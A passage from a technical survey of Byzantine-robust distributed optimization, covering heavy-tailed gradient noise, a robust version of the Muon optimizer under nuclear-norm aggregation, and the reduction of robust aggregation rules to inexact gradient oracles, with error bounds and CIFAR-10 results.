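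The unsquared definition may avoid this problem. If α is the momentum weight, the noise in a client's momentum has an expected length of order α^((p−1)/p)σ, which is finite and shrinks as α does. Balancing this noise against the error from old gradients in the momentum gives the same exponent (p − 1)/(3p − 2) without clipping. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* remarks that its proof extends to such noise in this way, but does not work out the details. The guarantee would hold only in expectation.

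In CIFAR-10 experiments by Tao and colleagues, heavy-tailed noise lowered the accuracy of three existing robust rules with mixing by 7 to 10 percentage points. However, the same kind of rule prevented the sudden collapses that occurred with plain momentum when there were no attackers. A robust rule can discard a few extreme vectors, but heavy-tailed noise can affect many honest clients in the same round.

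### Muon and other ways to measure distance

A neural network's parameters are mostly matrices, and the optimizer Muon uses this structure by replacing the momentum matrix with one that has the same singular vectors but singular values all equal to 1. If the momentum matrix is diagonal with entries 10 and 0.1, Muon moves equally far along both directions, whereas a Euclidean normalized step moves 100 times farther along the first.

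Muon takes the steepest-descent step under the operator norm, which measures a step by its largest singular value. The matching norm for gradients is the nuclear norm, ‖·‖_*, which is the sum of the singular values. Converting a Euclidean bound into this norm can multiply the error by √1,000, or about 32, for a matrix with 1,000 rows and columns.

Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, instead define robustness directly in the new norm. Suppose the average expected distance E‖z_i − z_l‖_* between two different honest vectors is at most r. A rule is a (δ, c)-robust aggregator if

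E‖R − z̄‖_* ≤ cδr,

where z̄ is the honest average, δ is an upper bound on the Byzantine share, and the rule does not use r. They also measure the differences between clients without squares:

(average of ‖∇F_i(x) − ∇F(x)‖_* over honest clients) ≤ G + B‖∇F(x)‖_*.

Clients send momentum and the server applies Muon's step to the aggregate. For L-smooth non-convex losses, the average of E‖∇F(x_t)‖_* then has an error floor of

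**4cδG/(1 − 4cδB),**

provided that 4cδB is below 1. The other terms vanish if the step size and the momentum weight shrink suitably as T grows. The conversion factor of 32 survives in the noise terms, because Malinovsky and colleagues still assume a Euclidean bound on the noise, but it does not affect the floor. The theorem holds for any norm and also covers sign-based steps and Euclidean normalization. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* had suggested the extension to Muon without proving it.

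As with κ₁, the floor does not become small when attackers are rare, because the definition has no squares. Malinovsky and colleagues note that cδ is at least 1/2 in the worst case, so the floor is at least 2G and B must be below 1/2. In the running example, with 16 zeros and 4 ones, cδ is at least 0.625, so the floor is at least 2.5G and B must be below 0.4. Malinovsky and colleagues prove separate guarantees for a definition with squares, where the error can shrink as the Byzantine share falls.

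In practice, Muon approximates the matrix it needs with a few steps of an iterative method. The theorem still holds if the approximation error is at most s in operator norm, with 1 − s − 4cδB in the denominator. Malinovsky and colleagues did not measure s for the five iterations they used in their experiments.

In those experiments, 5 of 25 clients were Byzantine and the clients held very different images. After 500 rounds on CIFAR-10, Muon reached 74% accuracy under an adaptive attack, compared with 41% for sign-based steps. Most of this gap reflects Muon's faster training, since without attackers the figures were 88% and 54%. A fairer test compared Muon with Euclidean normalization of each parameter block, starting both from the same trained network. Muon lost 0.8 percentage points less accuracy under one attack and 1.9 points less under another, but only the second difference was statistically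 clear. The choice of norm may therefore add little robustness of its own.

### Robust rules as inexact gradients

Each of these papers adapts an existing proof to the Byzantine setting by hand. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, show that this is often unnecessary. In optimization theory, a (ζ², a)-inexact gradient oracle is a procedure that returns a vector R(x) with

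‖R(x) − ∇F(x)‖² ≤ ζ² + a‖∇F(x)‖² at every x.

If honest clients send exact gradients that satisfy (G, B)-dissimilarity, an (f, κ)-robust rule is such an oracle with ζ² = κG² and a = κB². This follows from substituting one definition into the other. Any theorem about inexact gradients then applies, whatever the attackers do.

Gaucher and colleagues apply the reduction only to convex problems. They assume that every honest client's loss is convex and that the average loss is L-smooth and μ-strongly convex. Non-convex losses, and so most neural networks, are outside their theorems. For gradient descent they reuse a result of Ajalloeian and Stich, which shows that the loss converges to within

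κG²/(μ(1 − κB²))

of its minimum if κB² < 1. With the smallest possible κ, this is eight times the lower bound for all algorithms.

The reduction does not need convexity, since it compares two vectors at a single point x. For non-convex losses, combining it with the descent inequality gives the same floor on the squared gradient that Allouah and colleagues proved directly. The paper's main new result, a faster algorithm, does not carry over to non-convex losses. Its number of rounds grows with √(L/μ) instead of L/μ, so it needs about a tenth as many rounds when L/μ = 100. However, it requires κB² to be below a limit of order √(μ/L), or about 0.1 here, instead of 1. If B² is as large as L/μ, this reduces the tolerable share of attackers from the order of 1% to 0.1%.

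Gradient noise limits the reduction more than non-convexity does. Removing σ² from the floor requires client momentum, but the error then depends on earlier rounds as well as on the current x, so it no longer fits the definition of an inexact oracle. Gaucher and colleagues acknowledge that the server must know which client sent which vector to reach the optimal error with noisy IID gradients, and their reduction does not use this information.
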